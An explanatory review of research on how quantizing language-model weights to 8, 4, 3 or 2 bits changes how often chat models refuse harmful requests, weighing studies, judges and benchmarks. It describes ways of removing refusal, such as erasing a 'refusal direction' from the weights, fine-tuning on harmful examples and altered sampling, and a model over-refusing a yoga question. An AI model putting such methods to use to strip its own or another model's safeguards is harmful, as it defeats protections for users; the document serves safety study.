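# The bit width at which quantized language models stop refusing harmful requests

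## How weights are rounded and how refusal is measured

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights. Developers usually publish each weight at 16 bits, in one of two number formats, FP16 or BF16, and this 16-bit original is the full-precision model. Weight quantization swaps every weight for a member of a small set of values, so that 8, 4, 3 or even 2 bits are enough to store it. The aim is to fit the model onto cheaper hardware. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits, 4.58 GiB in a popular 4-bit format and 2.95 GiB in a 2-bit one, according to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool. (llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers.)

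Chat models learn during training to decline harmful requests, and a quantized copy may decline them more or less often than the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on laptops and phones are mostly 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, and that people usually check the copies' capability but assume without checking that they still refuse harmful requests.

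Researchers disagree about how bit width affects refusal. Some think refusal declines slightly with each bit removed, while others think it holds up at 4 bits and breaks down below that. A third group thinks bit width plays a minor role and refusal depends mostly on the build, meaning a particular quantized copy made from one model with one method, tool and setting.

### Levels, steps and rounding error

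A code of *b* bits can take 2^*b* values, so 8 bits give 256 levels, 4 bits give 16, 3 bits give 8 and 2 bits give 4. The simplest scheme takes a small group of weights, spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and the largest of them, and moves each weight to the nearest level. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step size:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^*b* − 1)

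The divisor is one less than the number of levels because sixteen levels have fifteen gaps. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same operation as *q* = round((*x* − *μ*)/*s*), with the restored weight equal to *s*·*q* + *μ*. Here *x* is the original weight, *s* is the scale (the step size) and *μ* is an optional offset, which in this scheme is the smallest weight. The file stores one small integer *q* for each weight, but stores *s* and *μ* only once for the whole group.

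For example, a group with the five weights −0.090, −0.043, 0.011, 0.052 and 0.120 has a range of 0.210. The table gives each weight's value after rounding, with the rounding error (new value minus old) in brackets.

| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.090 | −0.0900 (0) | −0.090 (0) | −0.090 (0) | −0.090 (0) |
| −0.043 | −0.0431 (−0.0001) | −0.048 (−0.005) | −0.030 (+0.013) | −0.020 (+0.023) |
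| 0.011 | 0.0113 (+0.0003) | 0.008 (−0.003) | 0.000 (−0.011) | −0.020 (−0.031) |
| 0.052 | 0.0516 (−0.0004) | 0.050 (−0.002) | 0.060 (+0.008) | 0.050 (−0.002) |
| 0.120 | 0.1200 (0) | 0.120 (0) | 0.120 (0) | 0.120 (0) |
| Step size | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.070 |

At 8 bits, the rounding errors are in the fourth decimal place. At 2 bits, the weights −0.043 and 0.011 round to the same value, and 0.011 changes sign. The weight 0.052 is close to a 2-bit level, so its error is no larger at 2 bits than at 4. The bit width limits the error to half a step, but the actual error depends on the weight and on the other weights in its group.

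The rounding step grows 17-fold (255/15) from 8 bits to 4, about 2.1-fold (15/7) from 4 to 3, and about 2.3-fold (7/3) from 3 to 2. The 17-fold increase starts from a very small step. As a share of the group's range, the step is 0.4% at 8 bits, 6.7% at 4, 14.3% at 3 and 33.3% at 2, so going from 3 bits to 2 enlarges it more in absolute terms than going from 8 to 3. Any claim that refusal falls "with every bit" must take these unequal increases into account.

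Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the standard approximation for the average size of the rounding error. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, its variance is the step size squared divided by 12, and each extra bit cuts that variance by a factor of about four. The approximation assumes many fine levels, so it is unreliable at 2 bits.

The largest weight in a group sets the step for all the others. Adding a sixth weight of 0.330 to the five above doubles the range to 0.420, which doubles the step. Smaller groups limit this loss of precision to fewer weights, which is why, as Kurt explains, they often improve quality at the same nominal bit width.

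### What a 4-bit weight really costs

Smaller groups use more memory per weight because every group needs its own scale and offset. MLX, a machine-learning library for Apple hardware, stores one floating-point scale and one offset per group. If each takes 16 bits, a group of 64 weights at 4 bits takes 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. A group of 32 takes 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5.0 bits per weight. Eight-bit weights in groups of 64 take 8.5 bits each.

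The gap between the nominal bit width and the bits actually stored per weight is wider in the "k-quants", a family of formats that llama.cpp writes into its GGUF model files. Their names begin with the nominal bit width, and a final S, M or L marks a smaller or larger variant. The llama.cpp documentation lists the actual bits per weight for Llama-3.1-8B. Q8_0 belongs to an older, simpler family, but studies usually group it with the k-quants as the format with the highest bit width.

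| Format | Nominal bits | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16 | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 3.16 | 2.95 |

Scales account for part of the excess. The rest arises because the tool mixes bit widths by default, leaving some of a model's weight matrices at more bits than the label suggests. The mix also varies with the model, and Kaya puts Q4_K_M at 5.00 bits per weight on models of three to four billion weights. Q2_K uses barely half a bit less per weight than Q3_K_S, and over a bit more than a build that really uses 2 bits. Two studies of "2-bit" models may therefore have tested quite different amounts of compression.

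### How the methods differ

Round-to-nearest is the procedure of the worked example. It needs no data and treats every weight alike.

The k-quants also round within groups, but they nest the groups. Levine and colleagues describe blocks of 256 weights divided into smaller blocks, where each smaller block has its own scale and a further scale compresses those scales. Whoever makes the build can also supply an "importance matrix", a file of statistics from sample text that determine which weights the tool rounds most carefully, so two files with the same format name can hold different weights.

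GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the columns of a weight matrix in sequence. After rounding each column, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. It chooses these adjustments to minimize the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs on sample text run through the model. A single weight may end up further from its original value than plain rounding would leave it, provided the layer's outputs on the sample text stay close to the originals.

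AWQ also uses sample text, to find the weights that matter most. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, found that 1% or less of the channels in a weight matrix have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, and that the size of the signals passing through a channel identifies them far better than the size of its weights. AWQ multiplies those channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which reduces the relative rounding error in those channels. In one test, Lin and colleagues measured the perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) of OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. It was 10.86 at full precision and 23.54 after plain rounding to 3 bits. Doubling the top 1% of channels before rounding lowered it to 11.92.

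Vector quantization codes a short run of weights together, as an entry in a codebook of patterns, rather than rounding each weight separately. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) presents AQLM, which learns its codebooks from the model and represents each run as a sum of entries. With eight weights to a run and one codebook of 65,536 entries, each run takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight, not counting the codebook itself. Eight separately rounded 2-bit weights also allow 65,536 combinations, but those combinations lie on a rigid grid, while a learned codebook can put its patterns where the weights cluster. QuIP# uses a fixed codebook. It first rotates the weights so that their distribution is close to a bell curve, then codes them eight at a time on the E8 lattice, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026)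 describes as the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. Both methods are intended mainly for 2-bit builds.

GPTQ, AWQ and AQLM all quantize weights so as to keep a layer's output on sample text close to the original. Their objectives have no term for refusal, so they preserve it only as far as it depends on the same things as ordinary text. Builds with the same nominal bit width can therefore differ widely in how often they refuse.

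All of these methods can leave the activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, at higher precision. Other schemes also round the activations, or the cache that stores information about earlier text. Those schemes add a different kind of error, and the comparisons here cover only weight quantization.

### Where refusal sits in a model

A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples and preference judgements, which teaches it to decline some requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

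The opening words alone can largely determine whether a reply is harmful. The base version of the same model, without safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. When they instead started a safety-trained model's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. A third experiment is more relevant to rounding because it changed the weights. Six small training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the same chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first tokens changed the most. Unlike ordinary rounding, however, those steps moved the weights in a direction chosen to break refusal.

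If refusal depends on a few early word choices, a small change in the model's probabilities can switch a borderline response from refusal to compliance, or the reverse. Newer training methods may make refusal less fragile. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens far into the reply. Averaged over three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with the usual method.

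A second account is based on the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents the text so far at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in that space. They tested it on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. When they removed the component of the activations along this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

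Arditi and colleagues also showed that the erasure is equivalent to editing the weights. Let *r* be the direction, scaled to length one. Replacing each matrix *W* that feeds the running representation with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W* prevents the model from writing to that direction. This removes refusal but leaves most other abilities intact, so a weight change can stop a model from refusing while barely changing its score on a capability test. The effect depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

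Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises findings that whole families of directions can each control refusal, and that a model's internal marking of a request as harmful is separable from its decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. That shared trade-off may matter more for rounding than the geometry does, since it gives a reason to measure both kinds of refusal in every build.

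### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it answers, so a higher ASR means a less safe model. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, use ASR only for tests in which someone actively tries to get around the refusal, and otherwise use the term harmfulness rate. The refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a badly damaged model may produce text that neither refuses nor answers. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, but *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses the word for a build whose refusals rise by at least five percentage points while its text quality falls by at least five.

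The judge is the method that decides which replies count as refusals. The simplest judge is a keyword rule. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this rule cannot detect whether a reply is coherent or harmful, they added a second judge, a language model trained to spot harmful content. Kaya had a language model read the request and the full reply, then classify the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error, with the last category covering gibberish and repeated text. A keyword rule has no error category, so it counts gibberish without a stock phrase as a failure to refuse. Judges can disagree about the same reply,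 so a comparison between a quantized model and its original needs the same judge and the same prompts for both.

The shift is the change in a rate between the full-precision model and its quantized copy. The churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. For example, if a model refuses 80 of 100 requests, and its 4-bit copy answers ten of those but refuses ten that the original answered, the shift is zero and the churn is 20%.

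Four sets of prompts recur in this literature:

- AdvBench is a collection of harmful instructions put plainly, with no attempt at disguise.
- SORRY-Bench tests refusal systematically across many categories of unsafe request.
- WildJailbreak wraps requests in the tricks that real users have tried against chat models. It also has a harmless portion, written in the same style.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, many of which contain words that sound dangerous.

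A quantized model can do well on one prompt set and badly on another. Most safety-trained models refuse nearly every AdvBench prompt at full precision, so quantization can lower their refusal rate a lot but barely raise it. On WildJailbreak, the full-precision refusal rate is often near the middle of the range, so quantization can shift it in either direction.

From here on, "collapse" means a fall of at least ten percentage points in refusal of plainly harmful requests, compared with the same model at full precision. For example, a drop from 95% to 84% on AdvBench is a collapse, but a drop to 90% is not. Disguised requests are not counted. The ten-point threshold is a convention, though Kadadekar used the same one to look for builds that lose refusal but keep their text quality.

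## The view that every bit removed costs some refusal

Rounding error grows as bits are removed, and refusal seems to depend on a few early word choices, so one might expect refusal to decline steadily with bit width. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Q-resafe*, a 2025 conference paper in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues used four methods to quantize Llama-2-7B-Chat to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, then tested the resulting models on harmful instructions. The full-precision model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3%.

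| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 0.3 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM | 0.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA | 0.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) rises with each step down in bit width for every method. This agreement is more impressive because the methods work quite differently. AWQ only rounds the weights. AQLM, as used here, fits its codebooks and then trains the model further. LLM-QAT retrains all the weights while accounting for the rounding. QLoRA freezes the rounded weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. All sixteen copies, including the 8-bit ones, have collapsed by the ten-point convention.

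### Where the loss occurs

The next table gives the rise in ASR at each step, in percentage points.

| Method | 16 to 8 bits | 8 to 4 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.2 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| AQLM | 16.8 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| LLM-QAT | 14.8 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| QLoRA | 41.4 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 14.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that the attack success rate (ASR) rises most steeply from 4 to 3 bits and more gradually from 3 to 2. That is true of AWQ and QLoRA, but for AQLM and LLM-QAT the ASR rises more from 3 to 2. The description also leaves out the step from full precision to 8 bits, which brings the largest rise for every method except AWQ. About 90% or more of the rise at 4 bits is already present at 8 bits for AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, compared with 60% for AWQ.

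Rounding error alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. The rounding step is far coarser at 4 bits than at 8, so a loss of refusals that grew with the error would be tiny at 8 bits and much larger at 4. It seems more likely that the cause affects 8-bit and 4-bit copies about equally.

### Fine-tuning as a rival cause

Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is the obvious candidate explanation. The AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA copies were all fine-tuned on harmless conversations from the UltraChat collection.

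Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even when no weights are rounded. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over each of three ordinary datasets, then measured how often a GPT-4 judge gave its replies the highest harm score. The rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with one dataset, from 0.6% to 12.1% with another and from 0% to 18.8% with the third. These increases are about as large as the 8-bit losses for AQLM and LLM-QAT. QLoRA's loss is more than twice as large, but training settings might explain some of the difference, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

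The two teams used different prompts and judges, so the match is only suggestive. A proper control would be a full-precision model with the same UltraChat training. Chen and colleagues include a row for this model in their appendix, but it shows only the 0.3% from before training and a dash for the figure after it.

The study does give full-precision figures for models trained on harmful examples. The six for Llama match numbers that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already published, except that two are swapped, which suggests that they come from the earlier test. The figures for the study's second model, Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct, have no such overlap. Its ASR at full precision was 9.2% before training. After training on ten harmful examples, it was 42.3% at full precision and between 50.1% and 58.9% in the 8-bit copies. After 100 examples, it was 70.0% at full precision and 63.4%, 70.6% and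 74.3% in the 8-bit copies. The full-precision model therefore showed at least two thirds of the loss of refusal seen at 8 bits after ten examples, and about all of it after 100.

The choice of training data also matters far more than the choice between 8 and 4 bits. The 8-bit AQLM copy of Llama had an ASR of 17.1% after training on UltraChat and 75.3% after training on ten harmful examples. Going down to 4 bits added 1.4 points with UltraChat and 2.1 with the harmful examples.

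In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) trained a full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy on the same dialogue summaries, with 100 harmful examples mixed in. The attack success rate (ASR) was 89.42% for the full-precision model and 83.65% for the quantized one. Quantization did not raise the ASR in this test, though training that harmful left little room for it to rise.

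*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision models do, because rounding error first shifts the model and then distorts the path that training takes. The ten-example Gemma result is consistent with this. If the two causes compound, subtracting the effect of fine-tuning won't isolate the effect of rounding. Still, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, including this one, that quantization combined with training tends to weaken safety, while the results for quantization after training are inconclusive.

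The repair method in *Q-resafe* gives further reason to doubt that 8-bit storage causes the loss of refusals. For each prompt, it collects one reply from the full-precision model and one from the quantized copy, then trains the copy to prefer the full-precision model's reply. It updates only the weights scored as most important to safety. Repaired 8-bit copies had an ASR of 1.6%, so a model stored at 8 bits can refuse nearly all harmful requests. The repair also cut the ASR at 2 bits to 12.4%.

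### AWQ under altered sampling

AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it should give the cleanest test, but Chen and colleagues measured it differently from the other methods. Their main table lists its ASR on Llama as 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits under a "decoding attack", which leaves the request unchanged and alters how the model picks its tokens. Temperature controls how readily the model picks unlikely tokens, top-k restricts the choice to the *k* likeliest, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to *p*.

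Altered sampling weakens refusal at full precision too, so 0.3% is the wrong baseline for those figures. The paper contains the right ones, in a table that lists each sampling setting separately:

| Setting | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Rise, 16 to 8 | Rise, 8 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
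| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 3.3 |

The main table's AWQ figures are for top-p 0.7, the worst setting for both copies. In their discussion, Chen and colleagues compare them with the full-precision figure for temperature 0.95, which is 29.8%. Within a single setting, the 8-bit copy does 3.4 to 15.9 points worse than the full-precision model, and the 4-bit copy does another 0.9 to 3.3 points worse. Gemma shows the same pattern more strongly. Its figures rise by 5.6 to 7.3 points at 8 bits and by at most another half point at 4 bits.

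Even the smaller differences may not mean much. The table also covers copies that keep the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and round the rest, with no extra training. The 8-bit copy of this kind scored below the full-precision Llama in all six settings, by up to 4.4 points, which is more than any of the rises from 8 bits to 4.

Repeated sampling can also inflate ASR. If each reply has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in *K* attempts is

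1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With 49 attempts, a *p* of 0.3% gives 14% and a *p* of 0.6% gives 26%, so a difference of 0.3 points per reply grows to about 12 points. The appendix of *Q-resafe* describes drawing 49 replies per request under different settings and having GPT-4 select the highest-scoring one, but it doesn't make clear how many replies each figure in the table above is based on.

The AWQ row in the bit-width table gives 10.5% at 8 bits and 17.4% at 4 bits. Both are lower than anything in the sampling table, including the full-precision row, so they must come from other conditions. If those conditions were ordinary sampling, then 0.3% is the right baseline and AWQ raised the figure by ten points at 8 bits, with no fine-tuning to explain it. The 8-bit result is the hardest in the study for a sceptic to dismiss. But the same row rises 6.9 points from 8 bits to 4, at least twice the rise under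 any of the six sampling settings.

### What counted as an answer

The headline ASR comes from a keyword rule, so broken text could count as an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 unaltered AdvBench requests. With one reply per request, ASR under a keyword rule was 0%. With 100 replies per request at an ordinary temperature, it was 100%, but a language-model judge that graded the content put it at 50%. Some of the replies that passed the keyword rule were incoherent.

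Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rechecking their 8-bit and 4-bit results with a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies. The classifier gave an ASR of 38.9% at 8 bits and 41.5% at 4 bits, compared with 39.1% and 42.4% under the keyword rule, so broken text explains almost none of the AWQ figures at those widths. They report neither this check nor text-quality scores at 3 or 2 bits, where the check matters most.

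The result for the 2-bit AWQ copy is the most doubtful. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied AWQ to the base version of Llama-2-7B and measured an average perplexity of 6.36 at 4 bits, 7.02 at 3 and about 190,000 at 2. The paper explains that AWQ's scaling factors are too small to move important weights to a different level when there are only four, so the method becomes almost plain rounding. Such a model produces gibberish, which a keyword rule would score near 100% and a content judge near zero. The reported 38.6% fits neither, so the copy may have been less damaged than Zhao and colleagues' model, perhaps because its weights were quantized in smaller groups. The 3-bit figure is less doubtful, since perplexity barely rises at that width.

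### What is left of the view

The evidence that removing bits weakens refusal is strongest below 4 bits. Within each row of the bit-width table, the method and training data stay the same while the bit width changes, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why ASR rises by 8.5 to 25.0 points from 4 bits to 3. With AWQ, which uses no fine-tuning, it rises by 12.1 points. In the other three rows, rounding may be worsening the effects of training, but the added loss of refusal would still come from removing bits. The rises from 3 bits to 2 are also large, but without a check on the output text, it is unclear how much of them reflects harmful content.

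Between 8 and 4 bits, the evidence for this view is consistent, but the effects are small. Attack success rate rose for all four methods on Llama, and by 1.6 to 2.3 points for the three fine-tuned methods on Gemma after UltraChat. In the twelve AWQ comparisons under altered sampling, six for each model, it rose in eleven and stayed level in one. These comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same two models. The rises for the fine-tuned copies would amount to only 3 to 12 prompts on the full 520 instructions of AdvBench.

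Another of the paper's tests suggests that bit width is only a rough guide to refusal, even when formats with fewer bits do refuse less. Chen and colleagues tested three formats from bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library. ASR was 19.2% for the 8-bit format, LLM.int8(), which also rounds activations. It was 23.9% for NF4 and 35.2% for FP4, both 4-bit formats. The 11.3-point gap between the two 4-bit formats is larger than the 4.7-point gap between NF4 and the 8-bit format.

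The claim that refusal drops between 16 bits and 8 has the least support. Most of the reported drop comes from models that were also fine-tuned, and 8-bit models in other studies show no change in refusal. If that step is set aside, refusal falls very little from 8 bits to 4 and steeply below 4, which is closer to a threshold than to a steady decline.

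## The view that refusal holds at 4 bits and breaks below

According to the threshold view, a 4-bit copy refuses about as often as the original, and most of the loss in refusals occurs below 4 bits. Rounding errors grow quickly in that range. Smaller errors might leave the opening words of a model's reply unchanged, while larger ones might change them and stop the model from refusing.

### The claim in its 2024 form

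In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this claim, though about trustworthiness in general. They used GPTQ and AWQ to quantize Llama-2-13B-Chat to 8, 4 and 3 bits, then scored the quantized versions out of 100 on eight dimensions, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. Both methods depend on sample text, so the team made each 4-bit and 3-bit version three times with different samples.

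At 8 bits, every score stayed within 3 points of the original. At 4 bits, no score dropped by more than 5 points. The ethics score, which reflects how well a model recognises immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. At 3 bits, GPTQ lost about 50 points on toxicity and about 30 on robustness to unfamiliar kinds of text. It lost only about 8 points on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, so an ordinary capability check would have missed most of the damage. AWQ's largest loss at 3 bits was about 10 points, on fairness, and most of its other scores stayed within 5 points of the original.

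The toxicity result is the closest of these to a test of refusal. Despite standing instructions to leave out toxic content, the 3-bit GPTQ copy responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, and the less compressed models responded to between 10% and 60%. Hong and colleagues suspect that the 3-bit GPTQ copy had become bad at following instructions in general. It also failed to answer simple classification questions in the requested format and did very badly on a separate instruction-following test, where 3-bit AWQ did much better.

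The paper's "refusal rate" counts any reply outside the expected set of answers, such as one that neither agrees nor disagrees with a stereotype, so a confused reply counts as a refusal. The study shows that several kinds of good behaviour survive 4-bit quantization in one model, and that one method badly damages some of them at 3 bits. It doesn't show how often the quantized copies refused harmful requests.

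### Refusal on the GGUF ladder

Kadadekar measured refusal directly in six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The test covered seven levels of precision, from 16 bits down through Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S to Q2_K. Every version of a model answered the same prompts and always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were not tested at 16 bits, so their baseline is Q8_0, and the results would not show any loss of refusal between 16 and 8 bits.

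The paper measures refusal in two ways. "Direct refusal" is based on a keyword rule with about 15 patterns. "Judged refusal" is based on labels from a language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which classifies each reply as refusing or complying. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies from the safety tests and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and on 91.1% of the replies to AdvBench. Where they disagreed, Claude was mostly stricter about replies that combined harmful content with disclaimers.

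The middle column below gives the paper's largest change in judged refusal at each level, whether a rise or a fall, in percentage points. The right-hand column gives only the largest fall, calculated from the model-by-model rates in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same builds from Kadadekar's research project.

| Format | Largest change, up or down | Largest fall |
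|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.60 | none |
| Q6_K | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.73 | 0.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.73 | 1.3 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.18 | 3.6 |
| Q2_K | 16.36 | 8.9 |

Most of the entries in the middle column are rises in refusal, although the column has the shape of a threshold, flat down to 4 bits and climbing steeply after that. For example, the 8.18 at Q3_K_S is Phi-2's refusal rate going from 70.0% to 78.2%. The 16.36 at Q2_K is probably a mistake. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives 9.09 for the same entry, which matches another rise for Phi-2, and shows Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rising by exactly 16.36 points at Q2_K under the keyword rule. Falls in refusal also get larger below 4 bits, but none reaches ten points.

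Refusal rates change much more when measured by the keyword rule than by the judge. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of refusals, first by the keyword rule and then by the judge.

| Model | Baseline | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 / 100.0 | 90.5 / 99.5 | 80.0 / 96.4 | 36.8 / 97.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 / 100.0 | 66.4 / 100.0 | 95.0 / 100.0 | 92.7 / 100.0 |
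| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 90.5 | 84.5 / 93.6 | 34.1 / 82.9 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 / 70.0 | 55.0 / 72.7 | 56.4 / 78.2 | 55.0 / 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 / 91.3 | 22.3 / 92.7 | 19.1 / 90.0 | 12.3 / 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 / 99.8 | 94.5 / 99.5 | 84.5 / 100.0 | 80.9 / 96.1 |

The paper lists three GGUF builds that lost more than ten points of direct refusal: Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S (13.6 points), Mistral-7B at Q2_K (11.4) and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K (12.3). The list covers only builds whose text quality held up, so it omits the two largest losses, which were Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K (56.8 points) and Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K (50.0). Of the five losses, only those two exceed 18.3 points, the smallest change that the refusal tests could reliably detect according to the technical report.

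One 4-bit build also meets the paper's stated rule for a dangerous build, though the paper doesn't list it. Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M lost exactly 10.0 points of direct refusal with almost no change in text quality. The same model's direct refusal rate was far higher at 3 and 2 bits than at full precision. The judge scored its refusal rate at 100% throughout, so the 4-bit loss may well come from how the model worded its refusals.

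### Why the two measures disagree

The keyword rule misses refusals that it has no pattern for. The clearest case is Mistral-7B, which tends to decline in hedged language, such as saying that it would rather not discuss something. At Q8_0, the rule counts 23.6% of its responses as refusals, while the judge counts 91.3%. Quantization can also change how a model phrases its refusals, which distorts comparisons between a model and its quantized copies if the rule misses more refusals at one bit width than at another. The share of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals that began with its most common opening was 51 percentage points lower at Q2_K than at full precision, and its refusals were about 74 tokens longer on average. Some of its apparent loss of refusal is probably a change of phrasing.

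The judge has weaknesses too. Its only labels were refusal and compliance, with none for broken text, and according to the technical report, some low-bit output may have been garbled. The GGUF labels for the two Llama models also seem to come from an earlier round that used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, while the later rounds with Gemma covered the other four models. The perfect scores for Llama-3.2-3B therefore deserve some caution. On AdvBench, the judge and the keyword rule agreed on 79% of replies at Q8_0, 77% at Q4_K_M and only 63% at Q2_K, so the measurements are least certain at the level where the break is supposed to happen.

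Both measures also pool 100 plain requests from AdvBench with 120 jailbreaks, which use tricks to get around refusal, so they can hide a loss on the plain ones. In its analysis of refusal wording, Banterhearts lists changes in whole percentage points, apparently for the 100 AdvBench requests alone. Phi-2 lost 19 points on that list at Q2_K, although its pooled rate fell by only 3.6. Both figures can be correct if it refused 11 more of the 120 jailbreaks. Mistral-7B lost 17 points on the same list, and the two smallest models lost 56 and 57. By the keyword rule, then, four of the six models lost at least 17 points on plainly harmful requests at Q2_K.

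The ladder supports the claim that refusal holds at 4 bits better than the claim that it breaks below. Down to Q4_K_M, no model's judge score fell by more than 1.8 points, and only one fall in the keyword score exceeded five points. At Q2_K, something clearly goes wrong in most of the models, but it could be a change of phrasing, a loss of coherence or real compliance. The best evidence of real compliance comes from Mistral-7B, because its two scores fell by similar amounts, 11.4 and 8.4 points.

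### Human labels at 4 and 2 bits

Kharinaev and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having people read and classify the replies, with a separate category for broken text. They also built a harder test from the English part of XSafety, an existing collection of safety questions. They asked GPT-4o ten times per question how likely a model would be to decline it on ethical grounds, dropped every question with an average score below 50 out of 100, and then removed poor questions by hand. They call the remaining 1,067 questions OpenSafetyMini.

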